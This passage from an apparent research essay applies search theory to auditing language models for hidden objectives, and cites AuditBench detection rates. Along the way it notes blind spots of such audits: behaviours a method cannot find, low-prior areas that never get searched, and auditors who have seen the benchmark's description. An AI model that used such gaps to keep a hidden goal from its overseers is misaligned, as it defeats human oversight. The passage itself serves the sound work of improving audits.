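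The errors in the estimates went in both directions and hardly shrank with experience. Some search managers halve the estimates of inexperienced teams, but that would only correct a consistent overestimate. People who gave higher estimates found slightly fewer objects, so the estimates could not be used to distinguish a thorough search from a poor one.

Detection probabilities calculated from W were more accurate. For the three kinds of manikin at Lansdowne, the exponential formula gave 50%, 40% and 38%, and searchers found 62%, 54% and 29%, an average error of about 12 percentage points. This was a lenient test because Koester and colleagues had estimated W from those same detections. The formula also assumes a random search, and the searchers walked once along a marked track. A proper test would use W from one trial to predict the results of another.

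An auditor who has spent a week examining a model will have an opinion about how likely they were to find a hidden objective. But like a search team in the forest, an auditor who finds nothing gets no feedback on what they missed, so more audits of that kind won't improve the estimate.

### What a trial of an auditing method needs

Someone has to know where the targets are in order to count the misses, so an audit needs planted behaviours. The field guides also require targets to be placed at random, whether or not they are visible from the track. Planting only behaviours that a favourite tool is likely to reveal breaks this rule in the same way as putting every manikin in a clearing.

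Searchers, whether people or programs, must not know what has been planted. Robe and Frost keep even the number of objects secret until the last searcher has finished. An auditor who knows that a model has exactly one planted behaviour, or has seen a list of the candidates, faces an easier search than an auditor examining a new model. If the auditor is a language model, its training data could include the published description of the benchmark.

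Blinding in field trials is incomplete, because searchers on a test track know that there is something to find. Analysts also leave false reports out of the calculation of W, so a searcher who reported every bush could get a large sweep width. A trial of an auditing method should also include models with nothing planted in them, to measure how often the method reports a target that isn't there.

The organisers also have to record effort. A sweep width can be applied to a new search because the length of the track is known and the searchers moved at their normal pace and used their normal methods. A success rate for an auditing agent is hard to use without the number of prompts, tokens or analyst hours behind it, because the real audit may have only a tenth of that budget.

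The hardest requirement to meet is that the planted targets resemble the real one. Koester and colleagues studied records of what lost people wore before choosing the colours of their manikins. Auditors have no comparable collection of hidden objectives that arose naturally, so they have to guess what one would look like. They can at least plant targets of widely varying difficulty and report the results for each kind separately.

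They also need many different targets. Running an agent a hundred times on each of ten models gives a thousand detection opportunities but only ten target placements. Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench has 56 models that share 14 behaviours, so an auditor who wants to generalise to a behaviour outside the set has a sample of 14, not 56.

### The missing distance

Lateral range, which is measured in the field experiment, has no clear counterpart in a neural network. It is a property of the path and the target, so the organisers can measure it with a tape before anyone searches. They can then apply the result elsewhere because, if a target is equally likely to be anywhere in an area, a path through the area is equally likely to pass it at any lateral range, apart from edge effects. A planner therefore needs only the area under the curve.

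Distance is hard to define between a prompt and the context that triggers a hidden behaviour, or between a probe and the representation it is supposed to detect. An auditor could count how many features of the trigger a prompt shares, or measure the angle between two vectors of activations. But a prompt that shares nine of ten features with a trigger may have no more effect than one that shares none. Even if detection did fall steadily with such a distance, the area under the curve would be useful only if an unknown target were equally likely to be at every distance from the auditor's prompts, and there is no reason to expect that.

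In search and rescue, the Coast Guard guide excludes man-trackers, investigators and trailing dogs from sweep-width experiments because they mainly find and follow information. For dogs that search by scent in the air, it warns that lateral range and even "detection opportunity" need careful definition. An auditing agent that follows up one suspicious answer with another question is more like a tracker than a lookout.

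An auditor can estimate a cell's detection rate directly, without W. Suppose a method finds 8 of 20 planted behaviours of one kind in a single standard investigation. If the exponential formula holds, the detection rate is α = −ln(1 − 0.4) = 0.51 per investigation, and two investigations should find 64% of the behaviours. But the result could also mean that 8 of the behaviours are easy to find and the method cannot find the other 12, in which case a second investigation would find nothing new. The trial therefore has to measure success at several levels of effort to distinguish these cases.

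## How to divide effort among cells of unequal prior probability

A searcher who has a prior mass and a detection rate for every cell can calculate the best way to divide the budget. The problem is to choose efforts x_i that maximise

P = Σ p_i(1 − exp(−α_i x_i)), subject to Σ c_i x_i = K,

where no x_i can be negative. If all cells are equally easy and cheap to search, the search should start in the most probable one. But each unit of effort there adds less than the one before, and eventually a less probable cell that nobody has searched becomes the better choice.

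### Equal marginal returns

When cell i has received effort x_i, more effort there raises P at the rate p_i α_i exp(−α_i x_i). Dividing this rate by c_i gives the marginal return per unit of cost. If two searched cells had different marginal returns, the searcher could raise P at no extra cost by moving a little money from the cell with the lower return to the cell with the higher one. Every searched cell in an optimal plan therefore has the same marginal return, λ. An unsearched cell has an initial return, p_i α_i/c_i, of at most λ, since otherwise moving a little money to it from a searched cell would raise P.

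A Lagrange multiplier turns this condition into a formula. The searcher maximises

L = Σ p_i(1 − exp(−α_i x_i)) − λ(Σ c_i x_i − K),

which amounts to paying a price of λ for each unit of cost. Setting the derivative with respect to x_i to zero gives p_i α_i exp(−α_i x_i) = c_i λ, so

x_i = (1/α_i) ln(p_i α_i/(c_i λ)),

or zero where that is negative. The budget determines λ. At a very high λ no cell is worth searching. As λ falls, cells enter the plan one after another and those already in it get more effort, until the total cost reaches K. Richardson suggests having a computer find the right λ by binary search.

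A zero derivative shows only that small changes to the plan don't help. Richardson rules out every other plan with an argument that follows Everett's 1963 work on Lagrange multipliers. Suppose that, for some λ ≥ 0, the plan x* maximises p_i b_i(x_i) − λ c_i x_i in each cell separately. Write C for the total cost of a plan. Adding up the cells gives P(x*) − λC(x*) ≥ P(x) − λC(x) for any rival plan x, and therefore

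P(x*) − P(x) ≥ λ(C(x*) − C(x)).

If the rival allocation uses no more effort than x*, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the rival cannot have a higher detection probability. This proof works for any detection function b_i, exponential or not.

### Three cells

Suppose that three cells have prior masses of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that all rates and costs are 1. The searcher starts in cell 1, where the marginal return is 0.6 exp(−x_1). This return falls to 0.3, the initial return in cell 2, at x_1 = ln 2 = 0.69. The searcher then divides further effort equally between the two cells, which keeps their returns equal, until both returns fall to 0.1. At that point x_1 = ln 6 = 1.79 and x_2 = ln 3 = 1.10, so the searcher starts searching cell 3 when total effort K reaches 2.89.

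A budget of K = 2 runs out before that. The conditions x_1 + x_2 = 2 and x_1 − x_2 = 0.69 give the plan (1.35, 0.65, 0), which finds the target with probability 58.8%. The marginal return in both searched cells is λ = 0.156, so another tenth of a unit of effort would add about 1.5 percentage points to that probability. The table compares this plan with simpler ones at several budgets.

| Plan | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
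|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 38.5% | 58.8% | 85.2% | 97.2% |
| In proportion to the prior | 35.8% | 57.3% | 84.3% | 94.7% |
| All in cell 1 | 37.9% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 60.0% |
| Equal shares | 28.3% | 48.7% | 81.1% | 96.4% |

Dividing effort in proportion to the prior is a natural rule, and at K = 2 it is nearly as good as the optimum. It needs about 5% more effort than the optimum to reach a 58.8% chance of detection, while equal shares need 33% more. The rule does worse with small and large budgets. At K = 1 it is worse than putting everything into cell 1, because it spends effort on cell 3 far too early. At K = 10 its overall miss probability is 5.3%, nearly twice the optimum's 2.8%, and it is worse than equal shares because cell 3 gets only a tenth of the effort.

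When the budget is large enough for the optimal plan to search every cell, and all cells have the same rate α and the same cost per unit, the solution simplifies. Pierce (1978), in *A New Look at the Relation Between Information Theory and Search Theory*, gives it in a form equivalent to

x_i = K/n + (1/α)(ln p_i − average of ln p_j),

where n is the number of cells and K is measured in units of effort. Each cell gets an equal share plus a correction that doesn't depend on the budget. In the example, cell 1 always gets 1.79 units more than cell 3 once all three cells are in the plan. At K = 5 the efforts are 2.50, 1.80 and 0.70. As the budget grows, the corrections matter less and the plan approaches equal shares.

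### The map after a failed search

If the search finds nothing, the probability of each cell is proportional to p_i exp(−α_i x_i). In an optimal plan, this quantity equals c_i λ/α_i for every searched cell. If the rates α_i and costs c_i are the same in every cell, all the searched cells therefore end up equally probable. In the three-cell example, the probabilities change as follows.

| Effort spent without success | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
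|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 2.89 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Hong (2022) proved in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* that the same levelling happens for any continuous prior if detection is exponential with the same rate everywhere.

When detection rates differ, the posterior probabilities of the searched cells are proportional to c_i/α_i, the ratio of cost to detection rate. Suppose two cells are equally probable and cost the same to search, but cell 1 has a detection rate of 1 and cell 2 has a rate of 2. The search starts in cell 2 and expands to include cell 1 after 0.35 units of effort. Cell 1 then gets two thirds of the effort, because its returns fall more slowly, and its probability stays at two thirds for as long as the search keeps failing. An auditor who has divided effort optimally and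 found nothing should therefore expect any remaining target to be in the cells where the available methods work worst.

Evening out the probabilities makes the searcher less certain where the target is. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is zero when one cell has all the probability and largest when all cells are equally probable. In the three-cell example, entropy is 0.90 before the search. After a failed search with K = 2, it rises to 1.08 under the optimal plan, close to the maximum of 1.10, and to 1.05 if effort was proportional to the prior. It stays at 0.90 if the searcher divided the effort equally.

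As Pierce recounts, William Barker proved in 1977 that when every cell has the same exponential detection function, the plan most likely to find the target also leaves the highest entropy about the target's location if it fails. Among the detection functions usually considered, the exponential is the only one for which this always holds. Pierce interprets Barker's result to mean that the best search uses up the information in the prior as fast as possible.

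An earlier example by D. F. Mela had seemed to show that detection and information were largely unrelated. The target is equally likely to be in either of two cells, and the searcher has two looks, each with a 0.5 chance of finding the target if made in the right cell. Looking once in each cell finds the target with probability 0.5, compared with 0.375 for looking twice in the same cell. But looking twice in the same cell gives more information on average, because two failures there leave an 80% probability that the target is in the other cell. Pierce pointed out that Barker had measured entropy after a failed search, while Mela had averaged over failures and successes. By Mela's measure, maximising detection also maximises information in many cases with three or more equally searchable cells, though not when the budget is very small or very large.

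### A target lost near a known point

The same rule applies to a map without cells, where the searcher chooses how densely to search each point. In an example that Richardson attributes to Koopman, the prior is a circular normal distribution with standard deviation σ around a last known position. The searcher sweeps area at a rate R, the product of sweep width and speed. Define u = √(RT/(πσ²)), where T is the time spent searching. The optimal plan then covers a disc of radius σ√(2u), with a coverage of u − r²/(2σ²) at distance r from the centre, and

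P = 1 − (1 + u)exp(−u).

If σ = 10 nautical miles and an aircraft has a sweep width of 2 nautical miles and a speed of 100 knots, then R = 200 square nautical miles per hour. After one hour, the disc has a radius of 12.6 miles and the probability of detection is 19%. After four hours, the radius is 17.9 miles and the probability is 47%, and after sixteen hours they are 25.3 miles and 83%. Doubling the radius takes sixteen times as long because most of the effort goes back over the centre. The average time to find the target is 6πσ²/R, or 9.4 hours. Richardson notes that a series of expanding, overlapping sweeps can approximate this plan.

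### From the exponential case to a general theory

Koopman first derived the optimal allocation for exponential detection in his confidential 1946 report, *Search and Screening*. In *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953), he took up the more general question of how to divide limited effort between two related tasks. Miehle's *Numerical Solution of the Problem of Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1954) extended the problem to any number of tasks and gave a method that a computer could carry out. Koopman's 1957 paper extended his 1953 work to search and reached much the same results as the 1946 report by a different method. Charnes and Cooper's *The Theory of Search: Optimum Distribution of Search Effort* (1958) recast the problem as convex programming, a class of problems in which a plan is the best overall if no small change can improve it. This allowed searchers to use methods developed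 for linear programming.

De Guenin dropped the exponential assumption in 1961, on the grounds that it was fairly realistic for many military searches but not for others. With a general detection function b_i, the condition for searched cells becomes p_i b_i′(x_i) = c_i λ, where b_i′ is the slope of b_i. This equation has a unique solution in each searched cell if the function is "regular", meaning it starts at zero and has a continuous, positive and strictly decreasing slope.

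One reason to use other functions is that the detection rate may be uncertain, a case Richardson and Barry Belkin studied in 1972. Suppose the rate in each of the three cells follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it could be far lower or higher than 1. Averaging over the possible rates gives b(x) = x/(1 + x). With K = 2, the best plan is (1.34, 0.66, 0), nearly the same as before, but the probability of detection falls from 58.8% to 46.3%. Cell 3 now receives effort once K exceeds 2.18 instead of 2.89. The longer a cell is searched without success, the more likely its rate is low, so the searcher should turn to other cells sooner.

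### Plans that are best at every moment

In the three-cell example, the optimal effort in each cell never decreases as the budget K grows, so the searcher can follow one continuous plan that is optimal at every budget it reaches. Such a plan is called uniformly optimal. Hong notes that it is the best choice even if someone cuts the budget halfway through, and that it makes the search more likely to end early. It also minimises the expected time to detection, because that time is the integral of the miss probability over the search, and the plan keeps the miss probability as low as possible throughout.

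A uniformly optimal plan does not always exist. V. I. Arkin found the first sufficient conditions for continuous space in 1964, and Stone extended them in the 1970s. Hong gives two versions, both of which assume that cost is proportional to effort and that zero effort gives no chance of detection:

- For separate cells, it is enough that each detection function is continuous, increasing and concave, so that returns never increase.
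- In continuous space, it is enough that the detection function at each point is increasing and right-continuous, which allows it to jump at a threshold.

Search in continuous space requires no assumption of diminishing returns because the searcher can concentrate effort on part of an area. Suppose a sensor detects nothing at a point until the effort there reaches one unit per square kilometre, and then always detects a target. The target is equally likely to be anywhere in a patch of ten square kilometres. Three units of effort spread evenly over the whole patch would find nothing, but the same three units spread over three square kilometres have a 30% chance of success, and a fourth unit used on another square kilometre raises it to 40%. The patch as a whole therefore gives steady returns, even though effort at any single point achieves nothing until it reaches the threshold.

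A searcher can try to reach the best total allocation by making the best use of each increment of effort as it arrives. Stone (1973), in *Total optimality of incrementally optimal allocations*, proved under very weak assumptions that this works when the prior is a density over continuous space. For separate cells, Richardson gives the condition that the detection functions must be concave. The exponential function is concave, so the searcher in the three-cell example could build the optimal plan step by step.

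The method can fail badly when a cell does not have diminishing returns. Suppose cell A has prior probability 0.6, but the first unit of effort there is preparation that finds nothing. During the second unit, the detection probability rises steadily from 0 to 1. Cell B has prior probability 0.4, and each unit of effort there finds half of what earlier units missed.

The best plan is to spend everything in B when K = 1, for a 20% chance of success, and everything in A when K = 2, for a 60% chance. No plan can achieve both, because effort spent in B cannot be moved to A. A searcher who always puts the next bit of effort where it adds most to the chance of success never starts on A, because the first bit of effort there adds nothing. That searcher has a 30% chance at K = 2 and can never do better than 40%. An auditor who must train a sparse autoencoder before inspecting any features is searching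 a cell like A.

Lagrange multipliers don't fully solve this problem either. For any multiplier λ above 0.3, neither cell is worth searching, and just below 0.3 the best plan puts two units in A, so no value of λ yields a plan for K = 1. *A General Algorithm for the Optimal Distribution of Effort* (1962) deals with such cases when each return curve consists of straight segments. If every curve gets flatter as effort increases, taking the steepest segments first works. For other curves, the paper gives a recursive method that finds the optimum for each budget. Even when returns diminish, indivisible looks may prevent the searcher from applying exactly the amount of effort the formula requires.

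Morse treated diminishing returns as almost part of the definition of a well-organised search. He argued that a sensible searcher always puts the next bit of effort where the expected return is highest, so the best opportunities go first and the returns must fall. This is true when every opportunity is available from the start, but in cell A the best one becomes available only after effort that looks worthless on its own.

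### When the prior is wrong

The searcher's estimate of the detection probability can differ widely from the true probability, which is b_i(x_i), where i is the cell that contains the target. In the three-cell example with K = 2, the searcher estimates 58.8%, but the true probability is 74.0% if the target is in cell 1, 48.0% if in cell 2, and zero if in cell 3.

In *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, Hong shows that another plan can have a higher true detection probability than the optimal plan throughout the search. In one example, two cells have unit rates and prior masses of 2/3 and 1/3, the same odds as cells 1 and 2 above. The optimal plan for K = 2 is again (1.35, 0.65). The rival plan always shifts effort towards cell 1, giving (1.69, 0.31) at K = 2.

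| | Optimal plan | Rival plan |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher's estimate | 65.3% | 63.2% |
| True probability if the target is in cell 1 | 74.0% | 81.6% |
| True probability if the target is in cell 2 | 48.0% | 26.4% |

Hong places the target in cell 1, where the rival plan does better at every budget above ln 4 = 1.39. But the rival is the plan that would be optimal for someone who gave cell 1 a probability of 0.8. It wins because the target happens to be in the cell that person favors more strongly. If the target is in cell 2, the rival loses by much more than it wins by in cell 1, so a searcher who believes the odds are two to one has no reason to choose it.

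The general result has the same limitation. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2025) proves under mild conditions that for any prior there is another whose optimal plan has a higher true detection probability at every moment. Choosing that other prior requires information about where the target is. The later paper accepts that nobody can maximise the true probability, since doing so would mean putting all the effort at the target's actual location.

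The estimate and the true probability agree if the prior is uniform and every cell has the same detection function, because the plan then spreads effort evenly, as in Koopman's random search. A uniform prior is not enough by itself. In the earlier example of two equally probable cells with rates of 1 and 2, the searcher's estimate at K = 3 is 87.2%, while the true probability is 82.9% in the harder cell and 91.5% in the easier one. (Hong's paper reports a true probability above the estimate for the harder cell, because of an algebraic slip.)

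Experts often disagree about the prior. Analysts usually average the competing priors, weighted by credibility, and find the optimal plan for the averaged prior. They could instead find the best plan for each prior and average the plans. Hong argues that averaging the plans can give a higher true detection probability, even though the usual method by definition maximizes the probability estimated from the averaged prior.

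Suppose two equally credible experts give cell 1 of two cells probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the detection rates are 1, and total effort K is 4. Averaging the experts' plans instead of their priors raises the probability of detection from 91.1% to 92.2% if the target is in cell 1, and lowers it from 79.3% to 76.6% if it is in cell 2. Under the averaged prior, the methods perform almost equally, with a detection probability of 87.5% for averaging plans and 87.6% for averaging priors. The choice matters more when the experts disagree more strongly.

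Hong's result for long searches is more reassuring. As effort grows without limit, the true detection probability of a uniformly optimal plan approaches 1, provided that the prior gives some probability to the target's actual location and that enough effort at any location would eventually find a target there. Hong concludes that such a plan is approximately optimal for a long search even when judged by the true probability. This only weakly supports the plan, because the true detection probability also approaches 1 under the same conditions when effort is divided equally among a finite number of cells.

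These conditions are hard to meet in an audit. If a method can never find some kinds of hidden behaviour, its detection function levels off below 1, and so does the true probability of success. Even if the conditions hold, convergence can be slow when the prior is badly wrong. In the three-cell example, the searcher starts searching cell 3 at K = 2.89. If the searcher had given cell 3 a probability of 0.001 and moved the rest of its probability to cell 2, that search would start only at K = 12.4. A cell with zero prior probability is never searched.

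## Searching one look at a time

The plans so far let the searcher divide effort as finely as needed, but many searches consist of whole looks, such as a dive to a site or one run of an audit test. Suppose a look in cell i costs c_i and, if a target is there, finds it with probability a_i, independently of earlier looks. With exponential detection, a look that uses x units of effort has a_i = 1 − exp(−α_i x). The searcher chooses the order of looks and stops when one succeeds.

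The best order comes from a simple index. Suppose k looks in cell i have failed. The next look there finds the target if the target is in the cell, escaped all k looks and does not escape this one. Before the search, that combination has probability d = p_i a_i (1 − a_i)^k. Dividing by the cost of the look gives the index

p_i a_i (1 − a_i)^k / c_i.

Under the index rule, the searcher always makes the look with the highest index. The order of looks is the same if the searcher instead updates the map after every failure and ranks the cells by current probability times a_i/c_i, because Bayes' theorem divides every cell's weight by the same number.

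### A worked order

In an example with three cells, A has prior mass 0.5, a = 0.4 and c = 2; B has prior mass 0.3, a = 0.5 and c = 1; and C has prior mass 0.2, a = 0.9 and c = 3. The table gives the index of each successive look.

| Look in that cell | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1000 | 0.1500 | 0.0600 |
| Second | 0.0600 | 0.0750 | 0.0060 |
| Third | 0.0360 | 0.0375 | 0.0006 |

The searcher looks in B, then A, then B again. The second look in A and the first look in C then tie at 0.06, so the searcher can make them in either order before returning to B.

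The searcher looks in C later, although a look there is the most reliable. The target has only a one-in-five chance of being in C, so the first look there succeeds with probability 0.18, slightly less than the 0.2 for A, and it takes three times as much effort as a look in B. C would come first only if a look there took less than 1.2 units of effort. A failed first look nearly rules out C, so the second look there comes thirteenth in the order.

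A searcher who follows the index uses 7.9 units of effort on average to find the target. Always looking in the most probable cell takes about 8.3, even if ties go to the cell that takes less effort to search. Looking in C first and then following the index takes about 8.5.

Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, took logarithms of the indices to show how the order develops. The logarithms for successive looks in cell i are evenly spaced, −ln(1 − a_i) apart. In a long search, each cell therefore gets looks in proportion to 1/(−ln(1 − a_i)), which is 51% for A, 38% for B and 11% for C. The prior masses and costs affect when each cell enters the order, but not these long-run shares. If the spacings are whole multiples of a common length, the order eventually repeats. For example, with a = 0.5 in one cell and 0.75 in another, the searcher eventually makes two looks in the first for every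 look in the second.

### Why the index rule minimises expected cost

The proof compares two orders that differ only in a pair of adjacent looks, u and v, in different cells. Let d_u and d_v be their probabilities of finding the target, as defined above, and let R be the probability that all earlier looks fail. The searcher pays for a look only if the search gets that far, so the expected cost of the pair is

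- R c_u + (R − d_u) c_v with u first,
- R c_v + (R − d_v) c_u with v first.

Putting u first saves d_u c_v − d_v c_u, which is positive exactly when d_u/c_u > d_v/c_v. The order of the pair does not affect the expected cost of any other look, because the search continues past the pair with probability R − d_u − d_v either way. Swapping two adjacent looks therefore lowers the expected cost whenever the first has the lower index. These swaps never put a cell's second look before its first, because a cell's index falls with every failure.

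The order is infinite, so the proof needs one more step. Any rival plan with a finite expected cost must keep returning to every cell, since otherwise it might go on forever without finding the target. The plan must therefore include the look with the highest index, and a finite number of swaps moves that look to the front without raising the expected cost. More swaps then move the look with the second-highest index into second place, and so on. After n rounds, the first n looks match the index order, so their expected cost is at most that of the whole rival plan. This holds for every n, so the full index order has an expected cost no higher than the rival's.

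Black's own proof is graphical. He plotted the probability of having found the target against the money spent, so each look adds a triangle with base c and height d. The expected cost is the area between the bases of these triangles and the line where the probability equals 1. Every plan with a finite expected cost contains the same triangles, and arranging them from steepest to flattest minimizes this area.

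The result holds even if the successful look ends early and so incurs only part of its cost. Counting half the cost of that look lowers the expected cost of every order by the same amount, half the sum of d × c over all looks. In the example, this reduces the average cost from 7.9 to 6.95 without changing the order.

In *Optimal Detection Search* (1975), Kadane and Simon proved a more general exchange result that also covers searches for several independent targets that end when any one is found. An audit might work this way if one hidden behaviour is enough to stop a release. The searcher again ranks looks by their chance of success per unit of effort, but a failed look in one cell no longer makes the other cells more likely to contain a target.

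### Who proved what

In unpublished notes on dynamic programming, David Blackwell found the rule that minimizes expected cost. Dynamic programming is a method for working out the best decision at each stage from the value of later stages. David Matula reported Blackwell's rule in a 1964 paper on periodic search orders. Black gave his proof a year later as a simpler alternative to dynamic programming. O. V. Staroverov had also solved the special case in which every cell has the same cost and the same detection probability.

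Milton Chew, in a 1965 dissertation and a 1967 article, considered instead how to maximize the chance of detection within a fixed number of looks. He proved that the index order does this for any such number when all looks take the same effort. Kadane (1967), in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, extended the result to looks that take different amounts of effort, with a fixed limit on the total. Nakai (1988), in *Search Models with Continuous Effort Under Various Criteria*, credits Blackwell with the solution for least expected effort and Kadane with the solution for greatest chance of detection. Hall (1976), in *Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities*, names Richard Bellman, along with Blackwell, Black and Kadane, as an independent discoverer of such rules.

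According to Clarkson, Glazebrook and Lin's *Fast or Slow* (2018), F. P. Kelly commented in 1979 that the search is equivalent to a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines to play. The search index is a version of the Gittins index, which solves that problem.

### A fixed budget

Minimizing expected cost is a natural aim for someone who will keep searching until they find the target. It makes less sense for an audit, because there may be no target. If π is less than 1, any plan without a stopping point has some chance of never ending, so its expected cost is infinite. Nakai credits Sheldon Ross with the first treatment of when to stop, in which the searcher weighs a reward for finding the target against the cost of searching further.

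An auditor with a fixed budget K can instead maximise the probability of detection within that budget. π doesn't affect the choice of looks, since it multiplies every index equally. The index order is also optimal here, as long as the budget runs out exactly at the end of a look. In the example, this happens when the budget is 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and so on, with both 6 and 7 possible because of the tie.

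With a budget of 5, the first three looks (B, A, B) cost 4 and find the target with probability 42.5%. Using the last unit on a third look in B raises this to 46.25%. But one look in B and two in A also cost 5 and find the target with probability 47%. The best plan for a budget of 4 contains two looks in B and the best plan for 5 contains only one, so no single order of looks is best for both budgets.

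The loss can be much larger when a single look takes most of the budget. Suppose a look in one cell takes 1 unit of effort and detects a target there with probability 0.75, while a look in a second cell takes 2 units and detects a target there with probability 0.9. With prior masses of 0.4 and 0.6, their indices are 0.30 and 0.27, so the index rule starts with the first cell. If the budget is 2 units, the searcher then has only enough left for another look in the same cell, and the detection probability is 0.375. One look in the second cell would have given 0.54. With a budget of 3 units, the searcher can look once in each cell, and the index rule is optimal again.

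Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after the task of choosing which items to pack, given their values and weights, in a bag with a weight limit. Kadane noted that a searcher can always carry out the solution. Each look in a given cell takes the same effort but is less useful than the one before, so an optimal set never needs the third look in a cell without the second.

### Kadane's Neyman–Pearson treatment

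Kadane's proof for fixed budgets uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests. A test specifies which observations count as evidence against a hypothesis. The total probability of these observations must stay below some limit if the hypothesis is true, and should be as high as possible if the alternative is true. The lemma shows that the best test uses the observations with the highest ratio of probability under the alternative to probability under the hypothesis.

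Kadane applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma to search by treating looks as observations. A look's cost, c, corresponds to an observation's probability under the null hypothesis, its chance of finding the target, d, to the probability under the alternative, and the budget to the limit on the false-positive rate. He first had to extend the lemma because the costs of all possible looks add up to infinity instead of 1. The result is a threshold λ, the discrete counterpart of the common marginal return in continuous allocation. The searcher makes every look with d/c above λ, none with d/c below it, and enough of those exactly at λ to spend the whole budget.

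The proof applies the multiplier argument from continuous allocation to looks instead of cells. This plan includes every look for which d − λc is positive and none for which it is negative, so no other plan can have a higher total of d − λc. Any plan whose total c is no larger therefore has no greater chance of finding the target.

A fraction of a look can mean either a partial look or a chance of making the whole look. If half a look takes half the effort and has half the chance of success, a searcher with a budget of 5 can make the first three looks and then half of the second look in A, for a detection probability of 48.5%. Tossing a coin to decide whether to make that whole look gives the same probability but uses either 4 or 6 units of effort, so the searcher meets the budget only on average.

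If neither is acceptable, Kadane's result still bounds the best plan within the budget. That plan does at least as well as the part of the index order that fits, and no better than the plan with a partial last look. At a budget of 5, these bounds are 42.5% and 48.5%, and the optimum is 47%. At 19, they are 93.2% and 94.0%. The knapsack complication therefore matters mostly when a budget covers only a few looks.

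### Looks that change with repetition

So far, every look in a cell has had the same chance of finding a target there. Kadane showed that the success rate and the cost can both change from one look to the next, as long as the ratio of detection probability to cost never rises within a cell. The searcher then uses each look's actual ratio as its index.

The detection probability may be uncertain. Suppose cell A's value of 0.4 is the average of two equally likely values, 0.8 and 0, and the true value is the same for every look. The first look in A keeps its index of 0.10, but if it fails, the true value is more likely to be 0, so the second look's index falls to 0.02 instead of 0.06. The order becomes B, A, B, C, B, A, and A no longer ties with C. Hall found conditions under which the rule remains optimal when detection probabilities vary randomly from look to look.

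The rule fails if a cell's ratio rises. In the earlier example, a cell with prior mass 0.6 needs one unit of preparation before a second unit is certain to find a target there. The preparation has a ratio of zero, so a searcher following the rule never starts on that cell.

The solution is to treat several looks as a block. A block's index is its total probability of finding the target divided by its total cost, and a cell's index is that of its best block. Preparation and the second look together have an index of 0.6/2 = 0.3, compared with 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for the first look in the other cell. The searcher should therefore prepare and look before trying the other cell, which gives an expected cost of 2.8. Looking once in the other cell first would raise this to 3.0.

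Kadane and Simon proved that this works for any set of rules about which looks must come before others. The searcher finds the block with the highest index among those that can come first, carries it out, and repeats with the remaining looks. Finding the best block is easiest when each look has at most one immediate prerequisite, even if several looks share the same one. An auditor who must build one tool before using it in several layers faces constraints of this kind.

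An optimal order may not exist if costs can become arbitrarily small. In Kadane's example, the cost of successive looks in one cell falls so quickly that infinitely many looks have a finite total cost, and each gives a better return than any look in the other cell. An optimal order would have to put all of these looks before any in the other cell, which no sequence can do. *The Discrete Sequential Search Problem with Nonrandom Cost and Overlook Probabilities* (1980) gives exact conditions for an optimal order to exist. This problem cannot arise if every look costs at least some fixed positive amount.

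### Fast and slow looks

A searcher may also have to choose how to look. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a squad that can search for a hidden bomb quickly with a dog or slowly with a metal detector. Each cell has a fast look that takes time t_f and succeeds with probability a_f, and a slow look that takes a longer time t_s but succeeds with the higher probability a_s. The aim is to minimize the expected time to find the target.

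One might expect the searcher always to use the look with the higher success probability per minute. Clarkson and colleagues proved this for slow looks. If a_s/t_s ≥ a_f/t_f in some cell, an optimal plan never needs a fast look there. But a higher ratio for the fast look isn't enough to rule out slow looks. They proved that the searcher can always use the fast look under the stronger condition

a_f(1 − a_s)/t_f ≥ a_s/t_s.

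Suppose that a slow look takes four minutes and succeeds half the time, while a fast look takes one minute and succeeds with probability a_f. The slow look is always best if a_f is at most 0.125, and the fast look is always best if a_f is at least 0.25. Part of the range between these values is easy to settle because four fast looks take as long as one slow look. If a_f is at least 0.16, the four fast looks are also at least as likely to find the target, and may find it sooner.

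The hard cases are those with a_f between 0.125 and 0.16. With a_f = 0.15, a searcher who is certain the target is in the cell should use fast looks, because they find it in 6.7 minutes on average, compared with 8 for slow looks. But four fast looks find a target there only 48% of the time, compared with 50% for one slow look. The slow look rules the cell out slightly more thoroughly in the same time, which matters if the target may be elsewhere. Clarkson and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the current probabilities and on the other cells. They proposed approximate rules that came close to the optimum in numerical tests.

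*Optimal discrete search with technological choice* (Kadane, 2015) gave plans for searching with any number of technologies, including a plan meant to minimise expected cost. Jake Clarkson found a counterexample to part of the expected-cost theorem with only two locations and two technologies, and Kadane published a correction in 2021.

### The cost of changing cells

The index rule also assumes that moving between cells takes no time or effort. But a ship has to sail to the next site, and an auditor may have to train a new probe before examining another layer. The exchange argument then fails, because swapping two looks can change how often the searcher moves.

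In the worked example, the index order B, A, B, A, C requires four moves, while the grouped order B, B, A, A, C requires two. Both contain the same looks and end in the same cell, so the rest of the search is the same. If moves cost nothing, the expected cost of these five looks is 5.87 in the index order and 5.92 in the grouped order. If each move costs 1, the figures are 8.40 and 7.15. The grouped order has the lower expected cost once a move costs more than about 0.04, or 4% of the cost of the least costly look.

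An index that depends on one cell alone can't account for the effort of moving, because the value of a look depends on where the searcher already is. An approximate method adds the effort of the move to that of a block of looks, then chooses the block with the highest ratio of detection probability to total effort. If moving takes as much effort as one look, a searcher arriving in B for the first time has an index of 0.15/2 = 0.075 for one look and 0.225/3 = 0.075 for two. The second look keeps the index the same, so it is worth making before leaving. This method ignores where the next move will lead. With many cells at different distances from one another, finding the best route is as hard as the travelling-salesman problem, even if a look always finds a target that is in the cell.

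## How often auditing methods find planted behaviours

AuditBench is the largest published set of trials on planted behaviours. An auditing agent that could only chat with the models identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of investigations, and the best tool raised this to 58.0%. Trials with human auditors are much smaller, and their results range from one correct verdict out of five to five out of five.

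### The AuditBench trials

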